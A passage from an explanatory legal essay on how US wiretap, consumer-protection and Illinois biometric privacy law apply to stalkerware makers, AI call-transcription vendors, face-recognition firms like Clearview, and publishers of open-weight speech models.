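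Fleming's company, pcTattletale, was one of more than 100 that federal investigators had been looking into since June 2021. It had already closed, after a data breach in 2024, when he became the first stalkerware maker convicted since Akbar. If one maker in a hundred were fined $5,000, the expected penalty would be $50 per maker, far less than a lawyer's advice costs.

Regulators have imposed other penalties. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission banned the company behind the phone-monitoring app SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business and ordered them to delete the data they had secretly collected. The following year TechCrunch linked the company to a new phone-spying operation. Zuckerman later asked the commission to cancel or loosen the order, and the commission refused in December 2025, according to EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO's Attempt to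 Evade Consent Decree* (2025). New York's attorney general obtained $410,000 from another developer, who also had to notify the people whose phones carried the software, as the Coalition Against Stalkerware reported. The notices, which had to include links to help for victims of domestic violence, were possible only because the developer could tell whose phones they were.

There is little evidence that any of this reduced stalkerware. The security company Kaspersky found it on the devices of about 67,500 users in 2019, 32,700 in 2021 and 31,000 in 2023, but it counts only its own customers, few of whom are in the United States. Most of the fall also came before the SpyFone order could have had much effect, and during a pandemic, when many couples were at home together and one partner had less need of software to watch the other. Smalley describes the market as burgeoning and attributes this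 partly to the lack of prosecutions.

### Selling the software and storing the recordings

Victims have had the most success suing toolmakers that stay involved after the sale. Javier Luis of Florida became friends online with Catherine Zang of Ohio. Her suspicious husband secretly installed a monitoring program, WebWatcher, on her computer, and it captured Luis's messages too. Luis sued its maker, Awareness Technologies, and a trial judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that the company had only made a product that someone else misused.

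In *Luis v. Zang* (2016), the Sixth Circuit revived the suit by two votes to one. Possessing an interception device does not by itself make someone liable to the victim, but Awareness had remained "actively involved" by running the servers that stored the intercepted messages, according to Courthouse News. The potential liability arose from the storage, not the sale, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog. The judges were deciding only whether the claim could go forward, so they assumed Luis's account was true.

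This rule favors software that runs entirely on the customer's machine. In 2016 a spyware company needed servers to collect the victim's messages and show them to the customer. An app built on open models could transcribe and search recordings on the customer's laptop, so its maker would never hold them. The maker could still face prosecution for selling a tool designed for secret listening, but anyone recorded would have a weaker civil claim against the maker.

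### AI that listens to customer calls

The largest group of recent cases concerns companies that use a vendor's AI to transcribe their calls. Most of these cases rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act. Section 631 forbids reading a communication in transit, and section 632 forbids recording or eavesdropping on a confidential one, unless everyone involved consents. Victims can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving harm (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025), so a company that broke the law in 10,000 calls could face a claim for $50 million.

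A participant in a conversation can't be liable under section 631 for wiretapping it, so vendors argue that their software is merely equipment used by the business on the call. In *Ambriz v. Google*, Misael Ambriz accused Google of wiretapping his call to Verizon's customer service, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI to transcribe calls and suggest replies to the human agent. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but allowed him to amend it.

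California judges use two tests for whether a vendor is an outsider. Under the extension test, a vendor that only captures and stores data for its customer is like a tape recorder, and becomes an eavesdropper only if it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, a vendor is an eavesdropper if it *could* use the data for its own purposes. The National Law Review reports that Google compared its software to a tape recorder and said it had not trained its models on the calls.

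Lin chose the capability test. On February 10, 2025, she denied Google's second motion to dismiss on every ground, according to Goodwin (2025). She also found it plausible that Google had read the calls in transit, because it learned what callers were saying before the business did or at the same time.

The wording of the statute supports her choice. Section 631 forbids reading a communication and separately forbids using what one learned from it. If a vendor had to use the data before it could be liable for reading it, the first ban would have little independent effect. Callers also cannot know what happens to a recording on a vendor's servers. The main objection is that almost any cloud company is technically able to use its customers' data, so a vendor can still count as an eavesdropper after promising in its contract not to use the data. That gives vendors less reason to make the promise.

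Several judges have since sided with Lin. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston applied the capability test to ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes phone orders for restaurants such as Domino's. The plaintiff had ordered a pizza, and the company's servers received her name, address and credit card details, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant to Proceed* (2025). In a later case involving Invoca, which analyzes calls for businesses, the judge found the allegations of undisclosed phrase-spotting and emotion detection sufficient for an eavesdropping claim, in line with two other trial courts (Holland & Knight, 2026).

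Appeals judges have been less receptive to these claims, though they have not settled which test is right. In July 2025, the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld a judgment for Converse over its website's chat feature in an unpublished ruling, *Gutierrez v. Converse*. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the evidence showed at most that the vendor could read customers' messages, not that it had read them in transit. The following month, the court dismissed a website-tracking suit, *Popa v. Microsoft*, because the tracking had not caused the concrete harm that federal courts require. In *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, Aiello presents *Popa* as the opposite approach to *Ambriz*.

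"Collapse" overstates what has happened so far. *Gutierrez* is not binding precedent, and the plaintiff lost after both sides had gathered evidence, while Ambriz only had to make a plausible allegation. *Popa* was about harm, not the definition of an eavesdropper, and the federal requirement of concrete harm doesn't apply in California state courts. Together, the cases suggest that plaintiffs can get a case started by plausibly alleging what a vendor can do, but that to win they may need evidence of what it did.

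The suits against Otter.ai raise the same issue in meetings. Otter's notetaker joins and transcribes video calls, and the plaintiffs allege that it does so without the prior consent of everyone present. In August 2026 a federal judge in California let state and federal wiretap claims and a claim under Illinois's biometric law go forward, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed a claim of unauthorized computer access and found that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy.

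Otter's case depends less on the capability test than Google's does. The complaint also concerns Otter's use of meeting recordings to train its AI, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). A vendor that trains on its customers' conversations uses those conversations for its own purposes, so it could be an outsider under either test.

Federal law alone has been less useful to callers. In January 2026, a judge in Illinois dismissed a suit against the phone company RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics. Holland & Knight points out that the plaintiff had relied only on the federal Wiretap Act.

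The California cases also give companies a reason to choose open weights. If Verizon ran an open speech model on its own servers, no vendor would receive the calls, and the model's developer could not use them. Neither test would then support a wiretap claim against an outside listener. Verizon would still need its callers' consent to record confidential calls, because section 632 also applies to participants. A business that warns callers and keeps the recordings to itself would comply with the law and protect its customers somewhat better. A business that gives no warning would be harder to catch, because no vendor's product descriptions could alert a plaintiff's lawyer.

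### Faces and voices in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. It covers fingerprints, eye scans, scans of hand or face geometry, and voiceprints (measurements that can identify a speaker). Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It may not sell the data. Unlike the federal Wiretap Act, the Illinois law covers a store that scans shoppers' faces on silent video.

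A voice recording is not automatically a voiceprint, and a photograph is not automatically a face scan. Software that only transcribes speech may therefore fall outside biometric privacy law. The law is much more likely to cover software that identifies speakers or compares faces with a stored list, because such software measures features that differ from person to person.

Victims can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, plus lawyers' fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that they need not show harm beyond the violation itself. In 2023 it held that every scan is a separate violation, in a case about fingerprint scanners at the restaurant chain White Castle. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers.

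Illinois changed that rule in August 2024. A person can now recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method. If an employer negligently scans a worker's face twice a day for 250 days without a release, the worker can now claim $1,000, where previously the 500 scans could have brought up to $500,000. Federal trial judges at first disagreed about whether the change applied to lawsuits already under way. A store that scans 20,000 shoppers without their consent could still owe $20 million.

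The largest test of biometric privacy law has involved Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from the web, computed a faceprint from each and sold police forces a service that searches them. In May 2022 it settled a suit by the ACLU in Illinois, agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police.

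A separate group of plaintiffs accepted a 23% stake in Clearview because the company could not afford a large payment. The lawyers valued the stake at nearly $52 million, and it means that people whose faces are in the database now benefit if the company prospers. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025, although attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected, partly because it did not stop Clearview from collecting images of faces.

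Clearview could keep selling to police outside Illinois. The Illinois law does not apply to state and local agencies or to contractors working for them, so the five-year ban on sales to police there came from the settlement, not the statute. Texas also has a biometric law, which only its attorney general can enforce. Meta paid $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a Texas suit over face recognition in Facebook photographs. Few surveillance laws or licenses have produced a sum that large, but Meta was a rich company that had used the technology openly.

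### A model publisher, a recorder maker and a foreign police force

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a general speech model. A firm in Ohio builds the model into a smoke detector that secretly records conversations and sorts them by speaker. A police force abroad downloads the same weights and runs the model on recordings from hotel rooms.

The publisher faces little risk under the Wiretap Act. People use speech models for subtitles, dictation and medical notes, so the design is not primarily useful for secret listening. The publisher also intercepts nothing and, unlike the maker of WebWatcher, stores no recordings. The capability test doesn't cover the publisher because it has no access to what users transcribe. Illinois law also gives plaintiffs little basis for a claim. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court dismissed a claim over Apple's face and fingerprint recognition because the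 data stayed on users' own devices and Apple neither collected nor possessed it. The same reasoning would protect a developer whose model computes voiceprints on someone else's computer.

This protection doesn't depend on the license, so a publisher that bans surveillance is in almost the same legal position as one that uses the MIT License. The publisher's statements to users matter more, since advertising the model for secret recording would be a crime even if nobody bought anything. OpenAI at least advises against using Whisper on people recorded without their consent.

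A publisher can also be liable for its own conduct in making the model. People in Illinois could sue a publisher that computed voiceprints or face scans from recordings of them to train a recognition model. Such suits are hard to win when the work happened outside Illinois. Microsoft and Amazon defeated claims over a dataset of face measurements in 2022 because they had not downloaded or used it in the state.

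The Ohio firm faces the most legal risk of the three. Prosecutors could seize its stock and charge it with making and selling a device designed for secret interception, without having to find a victim. If it also stored customers' recordings, the people recorded could sue it under *Luis v. Zang*. Sorting conversations by speaker could bring claims from Illinois, and the Federal Trade Commission could ban its owners from the business. The firm has to advertise to get customers, and investigators can see those advertisements. Its customers also face legal risk, because whoever installs the smoke detector intercepts the conversations.

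Hallmere's lobby devices would be a harder case. If the camera and microphone are visible and the devices are sold as security systems, Hallmere can argue that it makes an ordinary product that some landlords misuse. Its emails to customers might then matter more than how the devices are designed.

American law poses almost no risk to the foreign police force. Courts have generally read the Wiretap Act as not covering interceptions abroad, and a foreign state is usually immune from suit in American courts, sometimes even when the victim is in the United States. An American citizen in Maryland, using the name Kidane, alleged that Ethiopia had infected his home computer with spyware that recorded his Skype calls. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed his suit because Ethiopia had planned and directed the spying from abroad, so the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States.

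Suppliers are easier to prosecute or sue. The Wiretap Act exempts contractors working for American governments but not those working for foreign ones, so an American firm that shipped a disguised recorder to the police force could be committing a crime. WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group instead of the governments that used its product, relying mainly on a law against computer hacking. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge cut that to roughly $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

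A police force that downloads an open speech model and writes the rest of the software itself has no such supplier. The model's publisher has sold the force nothing and doesn't know it uses the model, and the officers are subject only to their own country's law.
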